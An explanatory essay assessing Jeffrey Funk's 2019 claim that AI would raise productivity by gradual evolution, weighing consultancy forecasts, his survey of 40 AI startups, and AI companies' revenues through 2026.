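# Jeffrey Funk's argument that AI will raise productivity by evolution, not revolution

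## Before 2020: the forecasts of an AI boom and Funk's doubts about technology hype

Jeffrey Funk, a retired professor of technology management, argued in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum at the end of 2019 that artificial intelligence would take years to do much for economic productivity. He was disputing forecasts by the consulting firms Accenture, PwC and McKinsey of gains in the trillions of dollars. He expected AI to help as spreadsheets and computer-aided design had, with small gains each year that added up to large ones over several decades. He was writing three years before ChatGPT came out, and he meant narrow AI, which is software built for one kind of task, such as scoring loans or routing calls.

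Funk had followed forecasts of this sort for most of his working life. In *AI and Economic Productivity*, Funk (2019) recalls writing a doctoral dissertation on the economics of robotics and AI in the early 1980s. He later taught the economics of new technology as a professor at the National University of Singapore, and worked as a consultant after retiring in 2017.

### Productivity, and how much growth would count as a revolution

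Labour productivity is output per hour worked, and statisticians usually report it as a yearly growth rate. It can rise because workers get more equipment. Total factor productivity growth is the output growth left over after counting growth in both labour and capital. Suppose output per hour grows by 1.5% in a year, capital per hour grows by 2%, and capital earns a third of national income. The extra capital then accounts for about 0.7 percentage points of the growth (a third of 2%), and total factor productivity accounts for the remaining 0.8. Servers and data centres are capital, so a country that buys a lot of them for AI can raise its labour productivity even if its total factor productivity does not grow.

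New technologies have tended to show up late in both measures. The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics", and economists came to call this mismatch the Solow paradox. The mismatch did not last, and American labour productivity grew by nearly 3% a year from 1995 to 2004. The IMF (2025) argued that information technology had raised productivity sooner, and by more, than steam power did in its early years, and that people who expected immediate gains had expected too much.

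One explanation for such delays is the productivity J-curve, an idea that Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson developed. A firm that adopts a major new technology spends heavily on retraining staff, reorganising departments and cleaning up data. Statisticians count the hours spent on this work but mostly miss what it produces, which is a better-organised firm. Measured productivity therefore falls at first and rises later, when the reorganised firm produces more goods. This means that weak early figures don't refute an optimistic forecast about AI, but also that such a forecast can't be proved wrong if it gives no date.

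Funk put no growth rate on either "evolution" or "revolution", so the rates used here are not his. If labour productivity ordinarily grows 1.5% a year, a lasting rise to 2.2% makes little difference after one year, but the gap compounds. Over ten years, output per hour is multiplied by 1.015¹⁰, or 1.161, at the slower rate and by 1.022¹⁰, or 1.243, at the faster one. The faster economy ends up about 7% ahead (1.243/1.161 ≈ 1.07) in output per hour, and in output per person if people work the same hours. At 3% a year, roughly the pace of 1995–2004, the lead would be about 16%.

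A repeat of 1995–2004, sustained for a decade or longer, seems a fair minimum for a "revolution". A rise of 0.2 or 0.3 points is evolution. The 0.7-point rise in the example falls in between, and whether it counts as evolution or revolution depends a good deal on how long it lasts.

### The forecasts from Accenture, PwC and McKinsey

Accenture made the first of these forecasts in September 2016, when Purdy and Daugherty estimated in *Why artificial intelligence is the future of growth* that AI could double annual growth rates in 12 developed economies by 2035 and raise labour productivity by "up to 40 percent". (Funk quotes the productivity figure as "as much as a third"; the report's country estimates run from 11% to 37%.) The growth estimates varied widely by country. Accenture's announcement, *Artificial Intelligence Poised to Double Annual Economic Growth Rate* (2016), projected that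 annual growth would rise from 2.6% to 4.6% in the United States and from 2.5% to 3.9% in Britain, and would more than triple in Japan.

To make their forecast, Purdy and Daugherty worked with the consultancy Frontier Economics and adapted a growth model by the economist Robin Hanson, in which either a person or a machine can perform each task in the economy. They took the share of tasks open to machines from Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne's 2013 study of automation. They assumed that firms would realise half of that potential by 2035 and scaled the result by each country's capacity to absorb new technology. They also held long-run employment constant, so any extra output in the model raised labour productivity.

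Most of the gain, though, comes from how the model treats AI. Economists normally treat a new technology, such as electricity or railways, as something that raises total factor productivity. When Purdy and Daugherty modelled AI this way for the United States, it added $897 billion to output in 2035, less than 4% of a baseline economy of $23.8 trillion. When they instead treated AI as a new factor of production, a hybrid of capital and labour that works as an additional workforce and improves with use, the gain was $8.3 trillion. The idea has some merit, since software that could do a clerk's whole job would add to the supply of labour in a way that a better filing system does not. But nearly nine-tenths of the American forecast depends on it, and in 2016 nobody had data from any economy in which AI had behaved like that. Under the conventional treatment, Accenture's own model adds about 0.2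 points of growth a year, a forecast Funk could have accepted.

In *Sizing the prize*, first published in 2017, PwC forecast that AI could add up to $15.7 trillion to world output in 2030 alone, the last year of the forecast. Its technical companion, *The macroeconomic impact of artificial intelligence* (2018), explains how PwC reached that figure. PwC's economists first estimated how AI affects firms' productivity from statistical analysis of past data and the company's earlier work on job automation. With the German research organisation Fraunhofer, they also scored product lines on how far AI could improve quality, tailor goods to individual buyers and save consumers time. They fed both sets of estimates into a model of the global economy that tracks spending, jobs and trade between regions, and compared the result with a baseline in which world output reaches $114 trillion in 2030.

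Only $6.6 trillion of the $15.7 trillion comes from higher productivity. The other $9.1 trillion comes from consumers buying more because products are better, more personal and eventually cheaper. PwC acknowledged that quantifying product quality was the hardest step because it lacked earlier research to draw on. When it tested a version in which consumers valued quality gains 35% less, the total fell only to $15.2 trillion. Slower adoption would reduce the 2030 gain more, to $11.2 trillion if the world took until 2040 to reach the level of AI use that PwC expected in 2030. PwC also did not claim that AI would change the world's long-run growth rate, and it warned that other shocks could hide the effect in published growth figures, but the $15.7 trillion is usually quoted without all these qualifications.

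McKinsey's figure of $13 trillion by 2030 dates from September 2018. The International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for communications technology, issued a version of the analysis that same month as *Assessing the Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). McKinsey's economists simulated how quickly companies would adopt five kinds of AI, including computer vision and robotic process automation (software that carries out routine office steps, such as copying data between programs). They expected about 70% of companies to use at least one kind by 2030. They estimated that AI would add about 1.2 percentage points to growth each year, after subtracting the costs of the transition.

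| Forecast | Gain in target year | Relative size | Extra growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture, United States, AI as a new factor | $8.3 trillion (2035) | 35% above baseline | about 1.6 points |
| Accenture, United States, AI as a boost to total factor productivity | $0.9 trillion (2035) | 4% above baseline | about 0.2 points |
| PwC, world, main case | up to $15.7 trillion (2030) | 14% above baseline | about 0.9 points |
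| PwC, world, slow uptake | $11.2 trillion (2030) | 10% above baseline | about 0.7 points |
| McKinsey, world | $13 trillion (2030) | 16% of world output in 2018 | 1.2 points |

The growth rates for Accenture and PwC spread each gain evenly from 2016 to the target year, which makes the forecasts comparable but misstates their shape. McKinsey's economists expected growth to follow an S-curve, starting slowly while companies pay to learn and install the technology, then accelerating as competition spreads it. They thought AI's contribution to growth might be three or more times higher by 2030 than over the first five years, and cautioned that a slow start would not prove the effect was limited. PwC also assumed an S-shaped path in its main case, and tested a "delayed revolution" with a later and steeper upturn, which still gave $14.2 trillion.

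Funk mentions none of this in his article, though it narrows his disagreement with McKinsey considerably. Both expected the early 2020s to be unimpressive, but McKinsey expected a surge by the years just before 2030, while Funk expected more of the same. Poor productivity figures for 2020 or 2022 therefore could not have shown which of them was right.

### Funk's essay on hype, and the replies

Funk had already set out his wider doubts in *What's Behind Technological Hype?*, a Fall 2019 essay in the policy journal Issues in Science and Technology. The essay covers AI along with ride-sharing, blockchain, driverless cars, nuclear fusion and hyperloop (a scheme for sending passenger pods through near-vacuum tubes). Drawing on Robert Shiller's work on bubbles, Funk describes a story of rapid disruption that investors and journalists keep repeating to one another even though the economic evidence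 for it has not appeared.

Funk begins with 70 years of slowing productivity growth, citing the economic historian Robert Gordon, and concludes that people should expect less from innovation than they used to. Research has also become less productive. Drug companies, plant breeders and chip makers need many more researchers than they did 50 years ago to make comparable progress. Patents, scientific papers and venture capital have all soared, but Funk regards these as poor measures of innovation because they track activity and funding. His best example of a failed forecast is nanotechnology. In 2001 the US National Science Foundation predicted a market worth $1 trillion by 2015, but in 2019 sales of the two most celebrated nanomaterials, graphene and carbon nanotubes, were still far below $5 billion.

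The productivity record is more uneven than Funk suggests. His 70 years include the 1950s and 1960s, which he calls "glory years" for the transistor, the laser and the integrated circuit. They also include the revival of 1995–2004, which anyone extrapolating from the weak figures of 1990 would have missed. A long slowdown is a good reason to ask for evidence before believing in a boom, but it doesn't reliably predict whether one will come. In *The Downside of Tech Hype*, a shorter version for Scientific American, Funk was more careful and called the reasons for the decline "complex and unclear".

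Funk relies most on startup losses. The share of American startups that were profitable when they went public had dropped to levels last seen in the dotcom bubble, and the large ride-sharing companies had together lost more than $7 billion in 2018 (about $5 billion, according to his IEEE Spectrum article a few months later). Losses that large suggest that customers would not pay what the services cost to provide, but they are weaker evidence about productivity, because a young company may lose money while it expands and the gains from a useful tool can go to the businesses that buy it.

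Funk lists many groups that profit from technology hype, including venture capitalists, entrepreneurs, university press offices, technology websites that depend on page views, business schools and consultants. Business schools' entrepreneurship programmes multiplied from about 16 in 1970 to more than 2,000 in 2014. The number of consultants had grown fivefold since 1970, and they win clients by persuading them that new technology has made their current strategy obsolete. Martin Kenney of the University of California, Davis, one of the scholars who replied to Funk in *Combatting Tech Hype* in the journal's next issue, agreed that "disruptive" technologies help consultants' sales teams get access to clients, whether or not the technologies disrupt anything. All three forecasts came from firms that sell advice about AI. Their interest in high numbers doesn't make the forecasts wrong, but it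 is a reason to check the assumptions, which Accenture and PwC did publish.

As a remedy, Funk proposes five lines of questioning for any new technology. Is anyone using it, and what do the customers and the suppliers' accounts show? What advantage does it have over the old technology, and at what cost? Is anything improving that would bring the cost down? What happened to similar technologies? Where would later improvements come from: larger scale, new designs or better components? He applies the questions to ride-sharing, which uses the same cars, drivers and roads as taxis and adds to the same congestion. Better phones make a ride easier to book but don't make the car or the driver more productive. Online shopping, by contrast, steadily improved as faster and cheaper internet service let shops display clothes as well as books. For AI, Funk's precedent is Big Data, the earlier enthusiasm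 for analysing very large datasets, and he thinks it points to disappointment. He gives no figures for that comparison, and the conclusion depends on which precedent is chosen. The computer would instead suggest the Solow paradox followed by a boom.

Funk had blamed hype on a lack of good economic analysis. Brent Goldfarb and David Kirsch of the University of Maryland, who had just written *Bubbles and Crashes*, a book about speculation in new technologies, replied that the remedy was a different kind of analysis. Conventional methods help little when nobody can know what a technology will become, they argued, so analysts should study the stories people tell about it, as Shiller had urged. Such stories can inflate bubbles, but they can also draw money and talent into risky ventures that eventually pay off. Goldfarb and Kirsch were even prepared to welcome "awful, terrible, value-destroying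 failure" as a sign that people in an economy still take big risks, and they wondered whether giving up on such bets might do more harm than a little too much hype.

Funk differs here, because he wants investors to do the sums first. His questions work best on a technology with customers and a cost history, and investors who rely on them will tend to reject anything too new to have either. For those cases, Goldfarb and Kirsch suggest asking how much of the promised future depends on parts that exist only in the imagination. Accenture's forecast does badly on this test, since most of the gain it predicts for the United States depends on a kind of AI workforce that did not exist in 2016. But an investor can't use the test to predict which of the imagined parts somebody will build.

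## 2019 to 2020: the IEEE Spectrum article and its evidence from 40 startups

IEEE Spectrum published Funk's article online on 5 December 2019, updated it on 7 February 2020 and printed it that March as "AI: Expect Evolution, Not Revolution". Funk begins with much-publicised claims about saving energy, moves on to a survey of 40 American startups, and then looks at startup profits because he doubts the survey alone settles the matter.

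### DeepMind, Nest and smart meters

In July 2016 DeepMind, the London AI company that Google had bought two years earlier, announced that it had cut the energy needed to cool a Google data centre by 40%. Evans and Gao (2016) explained in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* that DeepMind's researchers trained neural networks on past readings from thousands of sensors, such as temperatures and pump speeds, to predict how efficiently the building would run under different settings. Other networks forecast temperature and pressure over the next hour to check that the recommended settings were safe. When the team turned the recommendations on in a working data centre, energy use dropped sharply, and it jumped back up when they turned them off.

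The 40% cut applies only to cooling, which is one part of a data centre's overhead, the energy it uses beyond what its computers need. Evans and Gao put the cut in total overhead at 15%. If overhead adds 20% to the computers' consumption, a 15% cut saves 3 units of energy out of 120, or 2.5% of the data centre's total.

Funk writes that he spent three years looking for similar results at other data centres and found "no evidence of important gains", but he missed some. DeepMind's *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018) described a later version of the system that controlled the cooling directly instead of advising human operators. It reported average energy savings of about 30% across several Google data centres after a few months. These were Google's own buildings and DeepMind's own figures, though, and later results from elsewhere were smaller.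 Mankowitz (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, reported savings of about 9% and 13% at two sites run with Trane, a supplier of building controls. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) described this evidence as two field experiments, not a broad and lasting rollout. The gains were real, but they did not spread as the 2016 announcement had led people to expect.

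Funk also cites DeepMind's 2018 loss of $571 million on revenue of $125 million, which suggests to him that demand was weak. But DeepMind was mainly a research laboratory. Hodson, in *DeepMind and Google*, an investigation for The Economist's magazine 1843, reported that DeepMind billed other Alphabet companies £54 million in 2017 and spent £200 million on staff alone. Such revenue depends on what a parent company agrees to pay its subsidiary, so it is little evidence of whether the cooling software works. Hodson is also Funk's source for the charge that the 2016 announcement was a publicity stunt, but the remark that DeepMind wanted "some PR" came from a single unnamed Google employee. More usefully, Hodson observes that Google was already running its data centres with algorithms before DeepMind existed, so some of the easier savings may have come earlier.

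In his essay for Issues in Science and Technology, Funk says that McKinsey's 2017 report on AI extrapolated from DeepMind's cooling result and from Nest Labs, another Alphabet company, to a 10% cut in energy use in Britain and other countries. The same number had come up in March 2017, when DeepMind was in early talks with National Grid, which balances Britain's electricity supply. Environment+Energy Leader's *DeepMind and National Grid in Talks to Use AI* (2017) reports that DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said it would be "amazing" to save 10% of the country's energy through optimisation alone. If McKinsey's figure came from that remark, it was a hope rather than a result. DeepMind's talks with National Grid later broke down.

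In the IEEE Spectrum article, Funk broadens his charge against McKinsey. He says it made "many" of its estimates by extrapolating from startups' claims, though energy is his only example. He also quotes a 2018 McKinsey estimate that AI techniques could create $3.5 trillion to $5.8 trillion of value a year. McKinsey Global Institute's *Notes from the AI frontier* based that estimate on more than 400 uses of analytics and AI in companies and other organisations. Consultants may judge such cases too generously, but that is a different fault from extrapolating from startups' claims. The charge also doesn't fit McKinsey's $13 trillion forecast, which came from a simulation of how fast companies would adopt AI.

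Nest, which made smart thermostats, lost $621 million in 2017 on revenue of $726 million. Looking into Nest led Funk to smart meters. The US Department of Energy had put some $4.5 billion into installing more than 15 million of them, and Britain was trying to install them throughout the country by 2020. Neither effort had much visible effect on energy use. Funk adds that the British government had cut its estimate of the yearly saving per household from £26 to £11.

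That cut is weaker evidence than it looks. The figures in *Smart meters will save consumers just £11 a year* (Mason, 2018) come from a report by a group of MPs and peers, who blamed the drop on delays and rising costs. They cover a combined gas and electricity bill in 2020 alone. *Rolling out smart meters* (National Audit Office, 2018) gives an expected average saving of £18 a year, which is £49 in savings minus £31 in added costs. Rising costs can therefore halve a household's net saving even if the meter saves as much energy as before.

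Later estimates do support Funk's broader view that the gains were modest. The UK government's *Smart meter roll out cost benefit analysis 2019* (2019) put the net benefit at £250 per household from 2013 to 2034, again about £11 a year. By March 2025 Britain had 39 million smart meters, still only a little over two-thirds of all meters. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Smart Metering Implementation Programme Costs and Benefits Report* (2025) estimated that those in place by the end of 2024 would bring £14.3 billion in benefits at a cost of £12.1 billion. But a smart meter only records a home's energy use and sends the readings to the supplier, which requires no AI, so these figures are weak evidence of what AI can do.

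### The sample of 40 startups

Funk then looked for broader evidence. He chose American startups because the United States has the longest history of startup success, so its AI firms seemed the likeliest to flourish. AI startups had received $9.3 billion of the $115 billion that venture capitalists invested there in 2018, or 8%, although he warns that some founders exaggerate the role of AI in their plans to attract money. He took names from lists by Crunchbase, Fortune and Datamation and kept 40 firms that were worth more than $1 billion or had raised more than $70 million in equity. (The heading of his table gives the threshold as $100 million, which nine of the 40 miss.)

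| Type of product | Firms | Examples | Funk's view of the effect on productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic hardware and software | 17, of which 7 in cybersecurity | OpenAI, Wave Computing, CrowdStrike | Basic tools pay off late; security offsets a rising cost |
| Task automation | 8 | UiPath, Algolia, ZipRecruiter | Four of the eight might raise it |
| Health care | 3 | Flatiron Health, Tempus Labs | Few firms, in a sector that is hard to computerise |
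| Transport | 3 | Zoox, Nuro | Driverless cars are not close |
| Finance | 3 | Avant, Upstart | None given |
| Agriculture or synthetic biology | 2 | Indigo Agriculture, Zymergen | None given |
| Others | 4 | Orbital Insight, SoundHound | None given |

Funk thinks that software for office workers is the most promising use of AI, so his case depends heavily on the eight automation firms. He sets aside Algolia, Conversica and Xant, which sell tools for sales and marketing, because he argues that one firm's extra sales are often another firm's lost ones. Better sales software may help the firm that buys it, but the economy as a whole gains little. ZipRecruiter, which sells recruitment software, may do more good than those three, but probably less than robotic process automation. Of the other four firms, Automation Anywhere, UiPath and WorkFusion sell robotic process automation. Brain Corp turns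 manual equipment into robots, which hardly counts as office software, so only three firms remain in the most promising category.

Funk's argument about sales software is good but incomplete. A tool that only helps a company win orders from a rival leaves total output the same, but one that lets ten salespeople do the work of twelve raises output per hour, even if market shares don't change. Funk allows for small gains "under certain conditions" without specifying the conditions.

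None of the eight offered generative design, in which engineers enter their constraints and the software proposes designs. Funk had expected a lot from these tools. He suggests that Autodesk, an established design-software company, may have been too strong for startups to challenge, or that the technology was not ready. The first explanation points to a weakness in his method, because a list of startups would miss any AI that Autodesk was developing for engineers.

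Funk reasons that the seven cybersecurity firms reflect a growing threat. A business that spends more each year on keeping out attackers is safer but doesn't produce more. This seems to explain why security software won't cause a boom, though productivity might well fall without it.

Funk reads the other basic hardware and software firms as a sign that AI was "still in its infancy", since someone has to build machine-learning tools before others can build useful products with them. His main example is OpenAI. He takes its vague mission, to benefit all of humanity, as a sign that specific products were many years away. OpenAI released ChatGPT three years later. A large number of toolmakers is a reason to expect late gains, but not small or gradual ones. A list of the best-funded computer startups of the 1970s would probably also have been full of firms making basic components, and no one could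 have predicted the productivity boom of 1995–2004 from it.

Funk draws most of his remaining inferences from industries where few or none of the 40 startups worked. Housing is the largest item of consumer spending in the United States, and none of the firms worked on it. Transport is the second largest and had three firms: one that detects distracted drivers, one building small delivery vehicles and one building driverless passenger cars. Executives at Ford, General Motors and Mercedes-Benz had recently become gloomy about driverless cars, after the industry had spent $35 billion developing them. Health care also had only three firms, a number Funk calls "oddly small" given the high hopes for the field. He connects this with the failure of IBM's Watson system in medicine and with *The Digital Doctor*, a 2015 book in which the physician Robert Wachter explains why health care lags other industries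 in using computers.

Gaps like these would matter more if each industry needed its own AI firm, but different industries can use the same office software. Builders and hospitals both use spreadsheets, and either could use robotic process automation for its invoices. Funk's table would not count that use as activity in housing or health care.

Funk gives no reasoning about productivity for the finance firms, the agriculture firms or the four miscellaneous firms, which together make up nine of the 40 startups.

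Funk also gives every firm the same weight, which may be the biggest problem with counting startups by type. In his essay for Issues in Science and Technology, he had criticised three Harvard professors for writing that a new venture's chances of success are low and "extremely skewed". If they were right, one of the 40 companies could matter more to the economy than all the others together, and knowing that most of them looked unpromising would not help much.

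### Profits, and the case of CrowdStrike

Funk admitted that his assessment of the 40 firms was "subjective", and he proposed profitability as a more objective measure. He had almost no figures for the firms themselves, so he used figures for the wider technology sector. He wrote that the share of technology companies that were profitable when they went public had fallen from 76% in 1980 to 17% in 2018, even though startups were waiting much longer before listing. He therefore expected most of the 40 to stay private for some time and to be losing money if they did list. He acknowledged that young companies often take years to turn a profit, as Amazon did.

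Funk's figure of 76% for 1980 seems to be a mistake, as it matches the figure for companies of all kinds. Ritter (2026), in *Initial Public Offerings*, a collection of data on American stock market listings, gives 91% for technology companies in 1980 and 15% in 2018. The fall was therefore steeper than Funk thought, but it wasn't steady. The share was 14% at the height of the dotcom bubble in 1999 and 2000, recovered to 71% in 2009, and then dropped again. It seems to depend a good deal on how willing investors are to pay for growth.

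Companies also changed in ways that make comparison with 1980 difficult. The typical technology company that listed in 2018 was 12 years old and had annual sales of $227 million, compared with 6.5 years and $64 million in 1980 (both in 2024 dollars). Early losses also did not always lead to failure. In Ritter's data, which leave out the bubble years of 1999 and 2000, loss-making technology companies with sales above $100 million beat the market by an average of 11 percentage points in the three years after listing, while smaller ones trailed it by 19 points. A company's sales at listing seem to have mattered at least as much as its profit.

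Funk also wrongly says that only two of the 40 startups belonged to public companies (Flatiron Health, which Roche had bought, and Cylance, which BlackBerry had bought) and that the rest were private. CrowdStrike (2019) announced on 14 June 2019 that it had completed its initial public offering and that its shares were trading on Nasdaq, almost six months before his article appeared. His table values the company at $3.4 billion, but its market value passed $12 billion during its first day of trading, according to CyberScoop's *CrowdStrike stock skyrockets on first day of Nasdaq trading*. The February 2020 update did not correct the error.

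CrowdStrike's public accounts partly support Funk. 451 Research's *Instant gratification in CrowdStrike's IPO* describes a company with $250 million in annual revenue that was still losing money, as Funk would have predicted. But revenue had more than doubled in a year while the loss stayed level, and existing customers were spending about 40% more than the year before. In his essay on hype, Funk had told investors to check what customers do and what suppliers' accounts show. CrowdStrike would have passed the first check easily and was improving on the second.

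Even good data on profits would not settle the question about productivity. Suppose a startup spends $15 million a year to make and sell software, charges its customers $10 million, and saves them $40 million in wages. The startup loses $5 million, yet the economy is $25 million better off. Funk could fairly answer that a firm with such a useful product should be able to charge more unless competitors hold the price down, so many years of losses are some evidence against the product's value. Profits can also overstate the gain in productivity. Funk had just dismissed sales tools that merely move customers from one company to another, but such tools might be very profitable, so it is odd that he then turns to profit as the more objective test of value.

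### Why Funk expected gradual gains

Funk expects the fastest productivity gains to come from robotic process automation, which continues a decades-old trend. He compares this automation to word processors, spreadsheets and computer-aided design, which gradually brought what he calls "huge gains in productivity" for accountants, lawyers, architects and especially engineers, who then designed better products for everyone else. He expects machine learning to add to these gains but cause far less disruption than other observers had predicted.

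The survey of startups gives some reason to think that large gains were not close in 2019, but it does little to show that they would be gradual when they came. That claim rests on the comparison with earlier office software. The comparison is reasonable for the products Funk was looking at. Robotic process automation takes over one routine step at a time, and someone has to set it up for each new job, much as someone has to build each spreadsheet. The comparison would be poor for software that could learn many kinds of office work without such preparation, but none of the 40 firms was selling software like that at the time.

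Within two days, SIGAI, the artificial intelligence group of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society for computer scientists, replied on its blog. *AI Revolution or Evolution* (2019) grants that Funk raises good points but objects that many of his examples "do not look like real AI". A product called "smart", such as a smart meter, isn't necessarily AI, and automation often works without AI. But the objection does little to defend the forecasts, because the forecasters used broad definitions too. McKinsey had counted robotic process automation as one of its five kinds of AI. A stricter definition would have removed some of Funk's disappointing examples, but also some of the technology on which the consultancies based their forecasts of trillions in gains.

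ACM SIGAI makes a stronger objection when it questions the emphasis on startups, since established companies and government laboratories also innovate. DeepMind's cooling system ran inside Google, and a bank or retailer that builds its own AI would not appear on a list of startups. Funding also reflects what investors hope to earn, which may be very different from what users gain. Funk might reply that well-funded startups are an early sign of where a technology is heading, but that would be more convincing if he had also examined large firms. He hardly mentions them apart from his remark about Autodesk and his discussion of Alphabet's subsidiaries.

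In its last objection, the group estimates that a technology takes about seven years to spread from its first users to its last, and that, given the usual difficulties of building a startup, a large effect on the economy takes at least a decade or so. It therefore suggests 2030 to 2035 as a fair date for judging whether AI has had a dramatic effect. This timing is closer to Funk's than the tone of the exchange suggests. He too had said that AI would take years, and he doubted that any of his 40 startups would give the American economy a big boost "over the next decade", which ends around the earliest date the group proposed.

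## 2020 to 2026: what became of the startups, and Funk's test of revenue

Funk expected most of his 40 startups to stay private for some time, and to be losing money if they went public. Examples picked with hindsight could support almost any conclusion about this prediction, so the table below selects firms by a rule. It includes the 12 firms that Funk valued at $1 billion or more, plus UiPath, WorkFusion and Brain Corp, the other three automation firms that he thought might raise productivity.

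| Outcome | Firms |
|---|---|
| Listed on a stock market | CrowdStrike (2019), UiPath (2021), ZipRecruiter (2021), Tempus (2024) |
| Sold | Flatiron Health (to Roche, 2018), Cylance (to BlackBerry in 2019, then to Arctic Wolf in 2025) |
| Still private in 2025 | OpenAI, Tanium, Automation Anywhere, Avant, Brain Corp |
| Not traced | Indigo Agriculture, Uptake, Xant, WorkFusion |

Of the four firms that listed, only ZipRecruiter had made a profit in the year before listing, roughly as Funk predicted. BlackBerry paid $1.4 billion for Cylance and sold it six years later for $160 million in cash plus some shares. UiPath sells robotic process automation, the kind of software Funk expected to bring the fastest gains, but its shares lost most of their value in the four years after it listed. A big stock market listing is hard to miss, so the four untraced firms probably include no success on the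 scale of CrowdStrike. Without OpenAI, the sample would look much as Funk expected, with CrowdStrike the main exception.

### OpenAI

Funk had taken OpenAI's vague mission as a sign that specific products were many years away. The company began selling access to its language model GPT-3 in June 2020, six months after his article, and released ChatGPT in November 2022. By late 2026 it had more than 100 million paying users and earned about half its revenue from businesses, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI第三季度营收首次达100亿美元，环比增长近50%* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had put off any listing until 2027. Its third-quarter revenue of $10 billion was more than the $9.3 billion that venture capitalists had invested in all American AI startups in 2018.

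OpenAI's mission statement was poor evidence about its products, because the organisation started as a non-profit laboratory and had little reason to describe something it might sell. Funk would have done better to ask one of his own questions for investors, whether anything about the technology is improving. In November 2019, a month before his article, OpenAI released the full version of GPT-2, a model that could write several coherent paragraphs on most subjects. A sceptic could fairly have doubted that anyone would pay for it, because it also strayed off topic and made things up, but language models had been much worse two years earlier.

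The worry about giving every startup the same weight was also justified, because Funk was right about most of the firms in this sample but wrong about OpenAI, which came to matter most.

### From counting startups to counting sales

In his later writing Funk relied less on lists of startups and more on sales. In June 2022, five months before ChatGPT appeared, he and Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, proposed market size as a check on inflated claims in *Blinded by the Hype*. They conceded that productivity is hard to measure and that output statistics leave out free services such as online maps, so enthusiasts can always say that the gains are hidden. But sales are easier to count, they argued, and people will buy a technology they find useful and easy enough to use, whatever the productivity statistics show. AI looked weak by this measure, with a market they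 put at $17 billion, against $446 billion for e-commerce in 2000, both in 2020 dollars.

Testing AI by its revenue is a good idea, but e-commerce is a poor comparison. When an online shop sold a $20 book in 2000, the whole $20 counted as e-commerce, although the shop had only supplied a more convenient way to buy the book. Most of the $17 billion in AI revenue paid for AI itself. Internet software is a closer match, and Vinsel and Funk's figure for it, $282 billion, is still about 17 times the AI figure. Their test also misses AI that a company builds for its own use, such as the software that ranks Google's search results, because nobody buys it separately.

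Funk returned to the comparison in MarketWatch in October 2024, this time with Gary Smith, an economist who writes about the misuse of statistics. They estimated that the internet had generated more than $1.5 trillion in 2000, in 2024 dollars, while generative AI was bringing in less than $10 billion. The extracts in Mind Matters' *Will the AI bubble pop louder than the dot-com bubble?* show their calculation, and some of the inputs look far too high. They multiply 361 million internet users by $113 a month to get $489 billion a year. AOL, then the largest American provider, charged about $22 a month, and at that price the same users would have paid $95 billion. They also assume that the average computer cost $5,101. Even with more realistic prices, the internet brought in many times more revenue in 2000 than generative AI did in 2024, so their conclusion about 2024 holds.

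Their estimate of AI revenue soon began to rise. In February 2025, in another MarketWatch article, excerpted in Mind Matters' *Funk and Smith at MarketWatch*, they put the 2024 revenue of AI companies at $10 billion to $30 billion and called this 50 times smaller than the dot-com total, a ratio that fits only the top of their range.

In May 2025, Funk and Smith made the comparison more like a forecast. Their MarketWatch article, summarised in Mind Matters' *AI is booming in every way except in productivity*, argued that revenue should appear long before productivity gains. This makes sense and fits the productivity J-curve, since a firm has to buy software before it can reorganise around it. They put AI revenue at $30 billion to $35 billion a year. Growth of 35% a year, which they considered very optimistic, would bring it to $210 billion in 2030.

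### What AI companies earned in 2026

If revenue was $35 billion in 2024 and grew by 35% a year, it would reach $47 billion in 2025, $64 billion in 2026 (35 × 1.35²) and $212 billion in 2030. The 2030 figure matches theirs, so 2024 seems to be the right starting year.

Figures for Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, come from a securities filing. The company submitted *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) to the US regulator on 2 November, before it listed its shares. Nolan (2026) reports the quarterly results from that filing in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. OpenAI is still private, so its figures come from press accounts of its reports to investors.

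| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2025 | $1.4 billion | about $3.8 billion |
| Revenue, second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | about $6.7 billion |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion | $10 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin, second quarter of 2026 | 19% | −150% |
| Adjusted operating margin, third quarter of 2026 | 15% | −109% |

Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). OpenAI's revenue in the second and third quarters was $16.7 billion, which brings the total to about $50 billion. If each company's fourth quarter matches its third, the total for the year will be about $77 billion, even without OpenAI's first quarter. The two companies' combined revenue would then be a fifth higher than the path that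 Funk and Smith thought very optimistic for the whole industry.

The two companies count revenue differently. When a customer buys Claude through a cloud provider such as Amazon, Anthropic records the full sale, whereas OpenAI records only its own share of some such sales, as 凤凰网 explains. Anthropic's total is therefore somewhat high by OpenAI's standards. But the combined figure would fall below $64 billion only if more than a quarter of Anthropic's revenue for the year were removed, and adding OpenAI's missing first quarter would offset part of that reduction.

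Adding the cloud companies' AI sales would give a much larger total but count a lot of money twice. A business may pay $100 to a software firm, which pays $60 of it to Anthropic, which pays $40 of that to a cloud provider for computing. Together, the three firms report $200 of revenue from $100 of spending. Much of the variation in published estimates comes from differences in how AI revenue is defined. In *A Budding Consensus on AI Revenues*, Bernstein and Cummings (2026) write that AI firms need $2.4 trillion to $3 trillion in additional yearly revenue by 2030, five to six times what they make now "under the most general possible assumptions". This implies current revenue of roughly $500 billion, several times the $77 billion from the two laboratories.

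Annualised revenue also causes confusion, because it scales up a recent month or quarter to a full year. OpenAI's was about $50 billion at the end of September and still about that in November. Its third-quarter revenue multiplied by four is lower, at $40 billion, because sales were growing during the quarter. OpenAI's revenue for 2026 will be less than either figure.

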